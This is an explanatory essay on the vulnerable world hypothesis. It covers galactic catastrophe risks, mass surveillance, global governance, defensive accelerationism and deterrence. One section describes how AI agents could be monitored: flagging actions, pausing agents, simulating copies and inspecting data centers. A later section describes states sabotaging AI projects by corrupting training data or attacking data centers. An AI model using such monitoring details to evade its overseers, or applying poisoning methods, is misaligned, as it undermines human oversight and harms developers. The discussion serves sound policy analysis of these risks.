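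A civilization that could cause a galactic catastrophe might have several reasons to do so. *Vacuum Decay*, an online version of the survey, mentions threats made for defense or supremacy, as well as a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale. Stone considers the wish to end suffering the most likely motive.

### Self-replicating probes and strange matter

A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them to other stars. Nobody has built one, but it would require no new physics, since living things already copy themselves. The novelist Charlie Stross imagined a single hostile civilization releasing probes that multiply and destroy every planet with signs of technology. Stone feared that no defense could withstand a probe that studied the defenders and redesigned itself.

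Finnveden is more hopeful, because Stross's probes kill civilizations that have only just developed technology, while an advanced one could watch for probes and destroy them before they built enough weapons. A probe also has to slow down and mine raw materials before it can copy itself, which gives defenders time to find it. A probe that doesn't slow down can still hit a planet as a missile, but it can't copy itself.

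In a follow-up post, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone suggests defending star systems by surrounding them with debris. A probe that struck a one-gram grain at 90 percent of the speed of light would release energy equivalent to about 28 kilotons of TNT, almost twice that of the Hiroshima bomb. The defense is weakest if the probes can multiply unseen around uninhabited stars, so much depends on finding them early, as with replicators on Earth.

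Strange matter is more speculative. In Bostrom's example, it spreads by converting ordinary matter. It might form when neutron stars collide, but nobody has observed it. Stone guesses there is a 20 percent chance that it is a real danger, and thinks an advanced civilization could probably repel or contain it with particle beams or gravitational waves. Unlike a vacuum bubble, lumps of strange matter would travel more slowly than light, so distant settlements could receive a warning.

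His follow-up also lists faster-than-light travel, which would remove the protection of distance, and ideas or messages that ruin whoever receives them. Known physics offers no workable method for faster-than-light travel, but such messages wouldn't need new physics. They would be a particular concern for AI agents that shared software, because a message could exploit the same flaw at every star it reached.

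### War between planets and war between stars

Settlements might also attack one another. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space would multiply conflicts. Rendall quotes his warning that beams from giant lasers might cross the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. Light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, while an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. Stone recalls Deudney also arguing that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be a point of no return, because its culture would drift away from Earth's and Earth could no longer control it.

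Deudney grants that the distances in the outer solar system and beyond would prevent such sudden attacks. Rendall wonders whether the delay matters if the energy arrives eventually, and whether lasers could work between stars. Basic optics partly answers the second question. A laser with a mirror one kilometer wide could produce a spot about half a kilometer across on Mars, but at ten light-years the spot would be more than 200,000 kilometers across and far too faint to do much damage. A mirror as wide as the Earth would shrink the spot at that distance to about 18 kilometers. An interstellar laser weapon is therefore possible in principle, but only for a civilization that can build on a planetary scale.

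The target could also move. An attacker ten light-years away sees where a space habitat was ten years ago, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. If the habitat changes its speed by one meter per second, it will be about 630,000 kilometers from where the attacker expected it. Finnveden thinks dodging may give defenders the advantage, though he is not very confident. A planet cannot dodge, so settlements that relied on dodging would have to be ships or habitats.

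Societies that are far apart may also have less to fight about. Rendall notes that Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight each other, presumably because they hardly interact. The most dangerous stage of expansion may therefore be the settlement of the solar system, when colonies are close enough to attack within minutes but too far apart to govern easily. Conventional war between stars looks harder for the attacker. Stone originally expected attackers to win such wars, but in his follow-up he leans toward defense, based on fundamental physics.

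### How likely is a galactic catastrophe?

In the online discussion of Stone's post, a commenter called Sharmake argues that most of the dangers either can be defended against or depend on doubtful physics. He thinks that once a civilization has surrounded even one star with a Dyson swarm, a huge collection of solar collectors and habitats, nothing could destroy it unless our understanding of physics is deeply wrong. A civilization with swarms around many stars would be even harder to destroy.

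Stone accepts that each danger on his list can probably be disregarded by itself, but thinks it likely that at least one or two are possible. This conclusion depends heavily on his guesses. He gives four speculative dangers, such as time travel and changes to the constants of nature, a 10 percent chance each of being possible, and says that a more conservative figure would be 1 percent. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one is possible is 34 percent at 10 percent each, and 4 percent at 1 percent each. In his follow-up, he says his estimate of the probability that any galactic danger is real varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 percent. These estimates are a good reason to study the subject, but they don't support the claim that doom is nearly certain.

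Some commenters hoped that settlements could escape by moving apart. Jelle Donders suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed, so no disaster could reach them all. Dan Keys pointed out that speeds do not simply add in relativity. Two probes that each travel at 0.7 times the speed of light separate at (0.7 + 0.7)/(1 + 0.7 × 0.7), or 0.94 times the speed of light, as measured from either one. A vacuum bubble could still catch them. If a ship fled at 99 percent of the speed of light and was 100 light-years away when the bubble formed, the bubble would reach it in about 10,000 years.

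Only the expansion of the universe could separate them permanently. Keys relayed an AI model's rough estimate of 20 billion years for fast probes, and Donders gave 100 to 150 billion years for our local group of galaxies to lose contact with the rest. A civilization would first have to survive by other means for far longer than the Earth's age of about 4.5 billion years.

### Stone's proposed solutions

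Stone originally recommended banning interstellar travel until people knew how to govern a galaxy. In his follow-up, he looks for plans that would let civilization expand. He argues that galactic disasters become inevitable only if the actors in space are powerful, numerous and divergent (acting independently, with values that drift apart). Removing any of these features would greatly reduce the danger.

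An enforcer could limit power by preventing any civilization from owning enough resources to cause a galactic disaster, but Stone worries that the enforcer might become corrupt or cause the disaster itself. Neighbors could instead agree to act together against anyone who exceeded the limit. This would keep the order decentralized, but Stone expects that among billions of civilizations, some would often break the agreement by pooling their resources. Strumia's figures suggest that triggering vacuum decay may take little energy but an extraordinary machine. If so, a limit on energy would not prevent it, and inspectors would have to look for the machine.

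Stone thinks divergence may be the easiest feature to remove. Founders could send the same AI systems to every star and update them from a central location. However, identical systems might all make the same mistake, and the central location would be a single point of failure. Updates would also be slow, since a question and its answer would take 20 years to travel between stars ten light-years apart. Stone finds it more reassuring that advanced civilizations might independently reach the same moral conclusions. They would only have to agree not to risk destroying the galaxy.

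Finally, people could keep the number of independent actors small. Machines without goals of their own could collect energy from other stars, while people lived in virtual worlds and could not affect anything outside them. Or civilization could found enough independent settlements to survive local disasters, but not too many to monitor. The best number depends on physics that nobody yet knows. Limiting the number of actors would protect humanity much less if alien civilizations exist, because humanity cannot choose how many of them there are or what they value.

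## Would preventive policing and global governance work, and at what price?

Stone feared that an enforcer strong enough to prevent a galactic disaster might cause one itself. The same problem arises on one planet, because Bostrom thinks only much stronger policing and governance could protect civilization against black balls in general.

### Four routes to stability

Bostrom considers four ways to live safely with dangerous discoveries: restricting technological development, changing human motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, and building effective global governance.

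Stopping technology altogether would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, which Bostrom thinks is unrealistic. He also thinks success would be a catastrophe because humanity would stagnate forever. Giving up a few dangerous lines of research makes more sense. One of his examples is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make it easier to build bombs. Its benefit, slightly cheaper nuclear power, would hardly make up for that risk. Such restraint can delay a weapon until a defense is ready, but delay doesn't help if no defense is possible.

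Even a narrow ban can work badly. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticizes Bostrom's proposals, argues that companies that want laser enrichment for power stations are the most likely to obey a ban, which would affect countries such as North Korea much less. The essay recommends faster research instead. If a weapon is ten years away and its antidote sixteen, doubling the pace of all research would cut the gap from six years to three. But this assumes that an antidote exists and that people could also manufacture and install it faster.

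Bostrom also expects little from changing human motives, since one willing user may be enough for a catastrophe. But he thinks modest changes might help indirectly, because if many people became slightly kinder, they might cooperate more and support stronger institutions.

Secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and caution can each help against some weapons, but none of them is a general solution. That leaves policing and governance, which deal with different dangers:

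| Vulnerability | Policing within states | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1: destruction is easy | Essential | Needed if any state refuses to police |
| Type-2a: powerful actors gain by attacking | Little help, and may make things worse | Essential |
| Type-2b: small harms add up | Ordinary enforcement is usually enough | Needed to make every state take part |
| Type-0: nobody expects the danger | Little help | Can pool judgments, but can also make the mistake |

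### The High-tech Panopticon

To stop an attack before it happens, police must see the preparations, distinguish them from harmless activity and arrive in time. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could probably handle a considerable part of the Type-1 dangers. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like.

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, which AI interprets in real time. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate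 body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both AI and people watch the officers for signs of abuse. Bostrom chose the sinister names to remind readers how a government might use such a system.

Encryption would not protect anyone's messages, because the tag could see what its wearer typed and read.

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is $1.12 trillion a year. World output is now somewhat above $112 trillion at market exchange rates, so his claim still holds, but only narrowly. He supposes that the price might fall to $140, and storage alone could take up a large part of that. One video stream of a megabit per second fills about four terabytes a year. At $15 per terabyte, storage would cost $60 per camera, so a tag with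 several cameras would exceed the budget unless the system quickly deleted most of its recordings.

He expects the system to pay for itself at that price even if it never prevents a catastrophe, because crime would fall and governments could spend less on police, courts and prisons. People might also trust strangers more. But they might become guarded and conventional if they believed everything they said was being recorded.

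### A thousand innocent people for every plotter

Plotters are so rare that even a very accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, and the system wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Even if it caught every plotter, it would also flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter.

Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To achieve that ratio, the system could flag at most 0.01 percent of innocent people, which would still imprison 800,000 of them.

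A second, independent check could help. If it cleared 99 percent of the 8 million innocent people, 80,000 would remain, or about ten for each plotter. But if it also cleared 1 percent of the plotters by mistake, 80 would go free. That could mean 80 ruined cities if nuclear weapons were easy to make, and if the weapon were a pathogen, a single plotter might be enough to cause a catastrophe. To keep the chance of missing any plotter below 1 percent, the system would have to miss fewer than about one plotter in 800,000. Its designers could hardly measure such a low rate with so few real plots to test it on.

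Continuous monitoring makes false alarms more common. If the system judged everyone once a day and made the same share of mistakes, it would raise 8 million false alarms every day, and the average person would set one off about once every three years. In one variation, Bostrom suggests showing each suspicious feed, without names, to 100 random citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. At that rate of alarms, everyone on Earth would have to review a stranger's feed about once every ten days.

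The harm depends on what happens after an alarm. An innocent person may lose a few minutes to an officer's brief question, or years to imprisonment. Bostrom mentions milder policies, such as making only people on a watch list wear tags, or keeping weakly suspected people away from dangerous materials and equipment. These would spare most people but miss any plotter who had never aroused suspicion.

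### Monitoring AI agents instead

Large AI systems are easier to find than human plotters because they run in data centers that use a lot of electricity. Felix Choussat, who writes about the spread of dangerous AI, considers physical inspection of these sites the most important basis for trust in an international agreement. Inspectors could count the chips, check whether the wiring between them allows new models to be trained, and confirm that tamper-evident seals are intact. They could also examine records of each job, including which agent or user ran it, when and for how long it ran, and how much computing power and electricity it used.

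False alarms about AI agents would matter less than false alarms about people. If 100 million agents each took a million actions a year and the monitor wrongly flagged one action in a million, it would raise 100 million false alarms a year, or one per agent. After each alarm, an operator could pause the agent for a few seconds while another AI checked what it was doing. Investigators could also run a copy of the agent in a simulation to see what it would have done next. A short pause usually does little harm, though it could be dangerous if the agent was controlling a power grid or helping a surgeon.

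Records of job times and computing power would reveal little about anyone's private life, but inspectors could not use them to tell a vaccine project from a weapons project. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to read what the agents were working on, including their owners' letters, medical questions and business plans. If people relied on agents for most of what they did, monitoring every agent closely would reveal almost as much about them as making everyone wear a freedom tag.

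Inspectors would also have to search more places as computing became cheaper. A few hundred inspectors might be enough while a dangerous model cost $1 billion to train, but if the cost fell to $1 million, thousands of companies and universities could afford to train one.

### States that refuse

Domestic surveillance does not solve Type-2a problems, because the states themselves have reason to attack. Bostrom adds that better control at home may make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. A global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and it could send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them. It could also keep some weapons itself in case anyone tried.

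Some dangers require both policing and global governance. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one state that failed to police its citizens would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if the first is otherwise well governed and refuses to police its citizens only because its constitution protects privacy. Voluntary cooperation would be unlikely to close every gap. If each of 195 states had an independent 99 percent chance of policing well enough, the chance that they all did would be 14 percent.

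Bostrom writes that with effective global governance, the solution to a problem like the safe first strike "becomes trivial", because the authority can forbid the attack. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that a government with the power to solve a problem may not want to. Most states have full authority to tax carbon emissions within their borders, yet they spend billions subsidizing fossil fuels because the subsidies benefit well-organized groups and the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. A world government could spread such costs over even more people. This argument gives good reason to doubt that a world government would manage the climate well. It is weaker for nuclear war, which would also kill the people in charge, though leaders who expected to be safe in a bunker might still take risks.

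### Should the machinery exist before the danger?

One compromise is to wait until a vulnerability is clearly visible and then build whatever the situation requires. Bostrom doubts there would be time. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon the next. The government would then have hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build.

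International agreements can be even slower. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that nuclear weapons could destroy them, yet the world spent more than $10 trillion on these weapons, and decades of effort have produced only limited disarmament. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, is more encouraging. Together they suggest that states can cooperate quickly when the sacrifice is small, but not necessarily when their security is at stake.

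The economist Robin Hanson is more willing to wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he expects concrete signs of trouble from AI to appear before it is too late, and he points out that people will understand the problem better later. That could well be true of dangers that grow gradually, such as an AI agent that has to gather resources before it can do much harm, but it is much less likely for a cheap weapon that anyone could copy as soon as its design appeared online.

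Bostrom suggests that governments could build a surveillance system in advance and use very little of it until an emergency. But he concedes that such a system would allow "turnkey totalitarianism". A would-be dictator would only have to switch it on, whereas building a surveillance state today takes time and gives opponents a chance to resist.

The safeguard he proposes is structured transparency. Several independent groups would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names removed where possible. Suppose there are five keyholders, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of coming under a dictator's control, and a separate 10 percent chance of refusing or being unreachable in a real emergency:

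| Keys needed | Chance a dictator gets enough keys | Chance the system works in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Over 99.99% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three of the five keys is a good compromise if the keyholders are independent. But a government that could threaten all five at once could get every key as easily as one. The software might also contain a flaw that let someone bypass the keys. Bostrom warns that even a system that worked perfectly might inspire other governments to build their own without the safeguards.

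He nevertheless thinks that building the system early might make totalitarianism less likely. Well-meaning people could design it carefully in calm times, whereas frightened or ruthless people might build a much worse one after an attack. This is possible, but a later government could still remove the safeguards from the surveillance system.

Bostrom takes no overall position on more policing and global governance, but thinks the case for them grows stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often miss this, and says Bostrom calls universal surveillance necessary only against weapons that could kill billions with a single malicious use.

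### Hanson's objections

In a blog post replying to Bostrom, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) argues that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance in the far future should also look for new dangers there. Bostrom had said little about the dangers of stronger governance because they were already well known.

He also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, because he has never seen data showing this. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher who compared weapons by how many people they could kill per dollar. By that measure, rifles and nuclear weapons were about equal, and the heavier weapons also needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small groups could do.

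This is good evidence against the claim that the world is already becoming steadily more vulnerable. It matters less for the hypothesis itself, under which a single discovery could create the danger. In Bostrom's altered history, the same kind of data would have shown no trend in 1932, a year before Szilard found the easy way to make a bomb.

Hanson also cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". Unlikely disasters can seem to justify extreme policies, but other unlikely disasters, such as permanent tyranny, seem to justify the opposite ones, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. He would prioritize making governments more competent, so that people could have the benefits of governance with fewer of the drawbacks.

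He acknowledges in *Beware Competent World Govt* that a competent world government could also be dangerous. He has long promoted futarchy, a system in which voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. He thinks existing kinds of government would be too incompetent to run the world for long, but a world futarchy might succeed. If its goal were to preserve itself while keeping people content, it might suppress every rival while the population slowly declined to zero.

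### The fear of one captured authority

A world government could cause the kind of devastation it was meant to prevent. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that states have so far come closest to causing such devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodians. The essay predicts that a global surveillance state would persecute dissenters and hold back new industries that might create rivals. Such a state would also have reason to look for black balls itself, because terrible weapons would help it keep control.

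None of the killings the essay mentions quite reached Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of humanity, and some happened in wars between states, which a world government might prevent. But the worst governments of the past controlled only part of the world. The essay accepts that more modest oversight, such as monitoring nuclear technology, could reduce risk without creating a single point of failure.

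A post on Econlib (2005) argues that rival states help to limit tyranny. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each leader's successor believes in it. To keep up with freer and richer rivals, the regime has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and some of them lose faith. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant. The post therefore identifies movement toward world government as the great political danger, and anything that solves the succession problem as the great technological one. A ruler who never aged or an AI that never retired would solve it.

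Supporters of world government reply that critics count only the harm governments do. A speaker quoted in IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* claims that the average person suffered less under the worst excesses of Stalin's regime than in Somalia without a government. Even if this is true, it only shows that some government may be better than none. A world of many states already has governments, so the comparison is little help in judging whether a single world government would be better than 195 national ones.

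### Does dangerous AI leave no alternative?

In *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, Choussat argues that some concentration of power is unavoidable. Superintelligent AI could design many new weapons, and he doubts that defenders could find an affordable defense against all of them. If even one weapon is cheap and unstoppable, the only solution is to prevent almost everyone from getting it. Some central authority would therefore have to build superintelligence first and use its lead to keep such weapons from others.

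A reply to the post reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Choussat hopes that a few rulers with vast wealth would support everyone else, since even a slightly generous ruler could easily afford it. The reply objects that many people enjoy power over others, often more than they enjoy helping them. It credits firearms for democracy, because nobles had to take peasants seriously once a peasant could shoot a knight. On this view, cheap offensive weapons protect ordinary people from their rulers.

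That argument works for weapons that can hurt a ruler but cannot destroy a society. A weapon that could destroy civilization would protect people from tyrants only until one of the thousands of people in the apocalyptic residual used it. *Resilience via fragmented power* argues that civilization is safer when power is divided, because no small group can dominate or destroy it. But if everyone had such a weapon, any one person could destroy civilization, even though power was evenly divided.

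*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* makes the most optimistic case for a monopoly on artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that keeping widely distributed AI safe would require panopticon surveillance, which would concentrate power anyway. It also claims that secure power would improve most rulers, because past tyrants feared rivals and listened to flatterers, while a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals and could always ask it for the truth. It estimates a 90 to 99 percent chance of a good outcome and a 1 to 10 percent chance of a very bad one.

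These figures are guesses, as the essay admits, and no ruler has ever had such complete security, but they help make the choice clearer. A single 5 percent risk is about as bad as making 50 discoveries that each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing devastation. If thousands of such discoveries lie ahead, a monopoly that ended the danger would be safer for civilization than a decentralized order, however much people disliked the monopoly. This holds only if the monopoly itself stays safe.

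### Does a singleton remove the vulnerability or move it?

A singleton could remove some dangers almost completely. States without armies could not fight one another, and one government could apply the same safety rules in every country. But factions might fight for control of that government, and some of the deadliest wars in history have been civil wars. Bostrom also acknowledges that leaders with great surveillance powers might be more likely to make foolish decisions about technologies with hidden risks.

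Suppose a world government changes its leaders every 20 years, and each change has a 2 percent chance of bringing in a regime that is cruel and impossible to remove. The chance that such a regime has taken power is 18 percent after 200 years and 64 percent after 1,000. A ruler who never had to be replaced would avoid this risk, but how well the government ruled would then depend on the first choice of ruler.

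If 195 independent states each ran the same risk, the chance that at least one turned cruel within the first 20 years would be 98 percent. The other states could shelter its refugees and resist its armies. But if any one state could devastate the world, having 195 states would be far more dangerous than having one. A singleton therefore reduces total risk only if the technologies it controls are so dangerous, and so hard to defend against, that the threat they pose outweighs the risk of permanent tyranny.

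How a singleton comes to power also matters. For the purposes of the hypothesis, Bostrom would accept a single superpower strong enough to impose safety on everyone else in an emergency. But its rivals would see it gaining this power and might attack while they still could, so trying to remove the danger of war in this way could cause a war.

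## Can a world without a central authority protect itself?

Independent actors can try to protect themselves without giving anyone power over all of them. They can develop defenses ahead of weapons, threaten to retaliate, and monitor one another. They can also put a single dangerous technology under joint control and stay independent in everything else.

### Defenses before weapons

The principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Bostrom points out that this can help even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order still matters. For example, a vaccine is much more useful if it arrives before the disease.

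Researchers and funders can follow the principle without a world government. They can choose to work on monitoring outbreaks or detecting secret weapons programs, and refuse to work on bioweapons. Bostrom also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

Moving even a small share of researchers from a weapon to its antidote can change which arrives first. Suppose the weapon takes 1,000 researcher-years to develop, the antidote takes 1,400, and 100 people work on each. The weapon arrives after 10 years and the antidote after 14. If 20 people move from the weapon to the antidote at the start, the antidote arrives after 11.7 years and the weapon after 12.5. But if a rival country hires 20 people to replace them on the weapon, it arrives after 10 years again, and the world is exposed for 1.7 years.

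Bostrom argues that the principle cannot solve a vulnerability by itself if means of protection are much harder to develop than means of destruction, or if destruction keeps the advantage even at technological maturity. In the second case, slowing the weapon's development only postpones the danger.

### Defensive accelerationism

*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) adds the political condition that protective technologies should not give more power to a central authority. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, first proposed this "defensive accelerationism" in a 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

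Buterin thinks decentralized and democratic politics does best when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all, and then rule by the strongest. He rejects decentralized technology that ignores defense, because someone could use the constant danger to make himself everyone's permanent protector. He also rejects centralized defense, because the central authority may itself cause the danger.

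He illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean most indoor air, and pocket testers can detect the virus in a breath. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. The outbreak ends within two months.

The filters can determine whether an outbreak grows or shrinks. Suppose each patient would otherwise infect five people, filters cut that to two, and the careful 60 percent neither catch nor spread the disease. Each patient then infects 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, each patient would infect two others on average, and the outbreak would grow.

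This defense would suit a decentralized order well, since it needs nobody in charge and works even if 40 percent of people ignore the advice. But an airborne disease is a favorable case, because filters work whatever the virus is. Nothing similar would protect a city if nuclear weapons were easy to make. The 2023 essay also cited smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer as reasons for hope, because people reduced them with later technology. But those problems built up over years and left plenty of people alive to solve them.

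The objection that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argue that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defenses, so people also have to slow down the dangerous technology. He accepts this argument when the risk is high and time is short, and considers two ways to slow the technology down: legal liability and a temporary cut in the world's computing power.

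### A map of future technologies

It is easier to choose which technologies to speed up if people know what could be invented later. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as almost random. Ćirković would prefer to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the dangerous ones, Bostrom's "black balls", and avoid inventing them. The map would resemble the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows the inventions a player needs before reaching any other.

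He compares the mapmakers to good car mechanics, who know what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail, without knowing every detail of every part. The mapmakers would ask what known physics allows and what engineers could plausibly build. They could combine surveys of experts, patent records and simulations, and score each possible technology on several criteria, allowing for vague or conflicting judgments.

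One objection is that there is too much to map. Some dangers might appear only when technologies are combined, and 10,000 technologies form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Orville Wright said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković thinks skeptics have to prove that mapping cannot work, but Wright's mistake is not evidence that this project is feasible. A partial map seems realistic, since biologists identified the danger of mirror bacteria long before anyone could make them, but it could not show that the unmapped areas are safe.

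A good map of the risks would also help attackers. Bostrom notes that assessing risks can increase them by creating information hazards, which are risks from spreading true information. Suppose one in 1,000 lines of research leads to a terrible weapon, and an attacker has time to explore only one. A map that narrowed the search to ten lines would make the attacker 100 times as likely to succeed. Even arguing about whether to keep information secret can draw attention to it. The debate among scientists over whether to publish certain bird flu results may have made the results better known than publication would have.

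Mapmakers could publish only broad warnings, such as a list of fields that funders should avoid, and keep the details secret. But then a small group would hold a catalog of the worst weapons anyone could build, and a single leak would expose it. A map is safest when it covers dangers nobody wants, such as an industrial chemical that might ruin the climate, because it gives attackers little help and everyone has a reason to heed it.

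### When does a threat deter?

A threat deters an attack when the chance of success times the gain is less than the chance of being caught times the penalty:

P(success) × gain < P(caught) × penalty

Suppose a thief has a 30 percent chance of stealing $10 million, so the attempt gains him $3 million on average. If he also has a 20 percent chance of going to prison, and would pay $20 million to avoid prison, his expected loss is $4 million and he doesn't attempt the theft. If the chance of prison falls to 10 percent, his expected loss is only $2 million and the theft is worth trying.

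For someone who fears no penalty, the right-hand side is zero. Even certain capture would not stop him if he values the result and has some chance of achieving it. An attacker who expects to destroy the police and courts along with everyone else is in much the same position. Deterrence can keep millions of greedy or angry people from using a weapon, but Bostrom considers it inadequate against sufficiently destructive technologies because the apocalyptic residual would remain.

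Liability is a financial form of deterrence. Buterin would place it mainly on AI users, because they decide what the AI does. He would also place it on companies that develop AI or offer it as a service, because many users could not pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster, which would give owners of computers and laboratories a strong reason to secure them.

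However, a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion considers a project that would earn $1 billion but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million, so its owners can expect to profit by going ahead. Compulsory insurance could help with moderate disasters, but no insurer could cover the losses if civilization collapsed.

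Harsh enforcement, such as universal surveillance, might even increase the number of people whom no threat can deter. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a large part of the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence of how common it is.

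### The attacker's dilemma

In 1984 the Irish Republican Army bombed the hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying. She survived, and the group warned that "we have only to be lucky once, you will have to be lucky always". Security experts call this asymmetry the defender's dilemma.

Long attacks can be hard to hide because a defender may need to notice only one step to expose the intruder. If each step has an independent 5 percent chance of giving the attacker away, a 20-step attack has a 36 percent chance of going unnoticed, and a 100-step attack has a 0.6 percent chance. Large conspiracies are hard to hide for a similar reason, since any member may talk.

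This leads to an argument that many independent powers could keep the peace without a ruler. They would have to make attacks unrewarding and easy to detect, and penalize any attacker they catch. States and firms can do much of this themselves by refusing to trade with an attacker, lend to it or believe its promises. They can also keep their detection methods secret, so that an attacker never knows how likely it is to be caught.

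A world without a central authority needs enough peaceful members at the start to protect itself. Suppose a peaceful actor gains 3 from dealing with another peaceful actor and loses 2 when it meets an attacker, while an attacker gains 1 from anyone. If a share x of the population is peaceful, a peaceful actor expects 3x − 2(1 − x), which exceeds the attacker's 1 only when x is above 60 percent. Peace tends to spread above that level because being peaceful yields more than attacking, but below it even actors who would prefer peace do better by attacking.

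The argument works well for attacks that take a long time or many participants, such as conquering a country or secretly training a very large AI model. It is much weaker for a weapon that one person can make in an afternoon. With the same 5 percent chance of detection at each step, an attack with two steps would have about a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed, and a member of the apocalyptic residual would not mind being caught afterward.

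### Weapons that survive a first strike

Among states, the most important form of deterrence has been the secure second-strike force, which Bostrom describes as hard to build. The United States kept some nuclear bombers in the air at all times, but this was very expensive and made accidents more likely. A large enough force of missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack, but it would also threaten the other side with a first strike. Missiles on trucks, which the Soviet Union deployed in 1985, were harder to hit, as were submarines.

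Suppose a state has five submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 20 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all five is about 0.03 percent, so the attacker should expect retaliation. If better sensors raised the chance for each submarine to 90 percent, the attacker would find all five 59 percent of the time. A reckless leader might take that chance, especially in a crisis. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI might make the oceans "transparent" in this way or locate every mobile launcher.

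Defenses can also upset deterrence. Suppose a country's missile shield stops 90 percent of warheads. If an enemy attacks with 1,000, 100 get through and the country is ruined. But if the country strikes first and leaves its enemy with only 50 warheads, just five get through. The shield is worth far more to an aggressor than to a victim. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty that limited such shields, which kept both of them exposed to retaliation. This complicates the case for defensive accelerationism, because some defensive measures, such as hiding submarines, make a first strike less attractive, while others, such as protecting cities, can make it more attractive.

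Deterrence also becomes less reliable as the number of powers grows, since each pair could go to war. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs, and a hundred would make 4,950. If each pair had an independent 0.01 percent chance of nuclear war each year, the total risk would be about 0.4 percent a year with nine states and 39 percent with a hundred. The pairs are not independent, and most states have no quarrel with one another, but a world of many armed AI agents would have far more than 4,950 pairs.

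### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals have reason to stop such a project before it is finished, because a state that built a superintelligence would have them at its mercy if it kept control, or endanger everyone if it lost control.

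They could begin by spying on the developers and then secretly corrupt the training data or the model. If this failed, they could openly attack the computers that run a data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. Burying the data center would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still damage it.

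Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default but has to be maintained. They say governments should make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. Governments should also build large data centers far from cities, keep advanced chips away from irrational actors, and accept inspections so that rivals can leave ordinary AI services alone.

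The plan is stronger than nuclear deterrence in one respect. Sabotage lowers a project's chance of success instead of punishing the attacker afterward, so it could stop even a leader who does not fear punishment. But it works only if rivals find the project in time, and a training run is harder to recognize than a missile launch. Rivals may also be unable to tell which run is dangerous, since a better method can make an ordinary run much more powerful.

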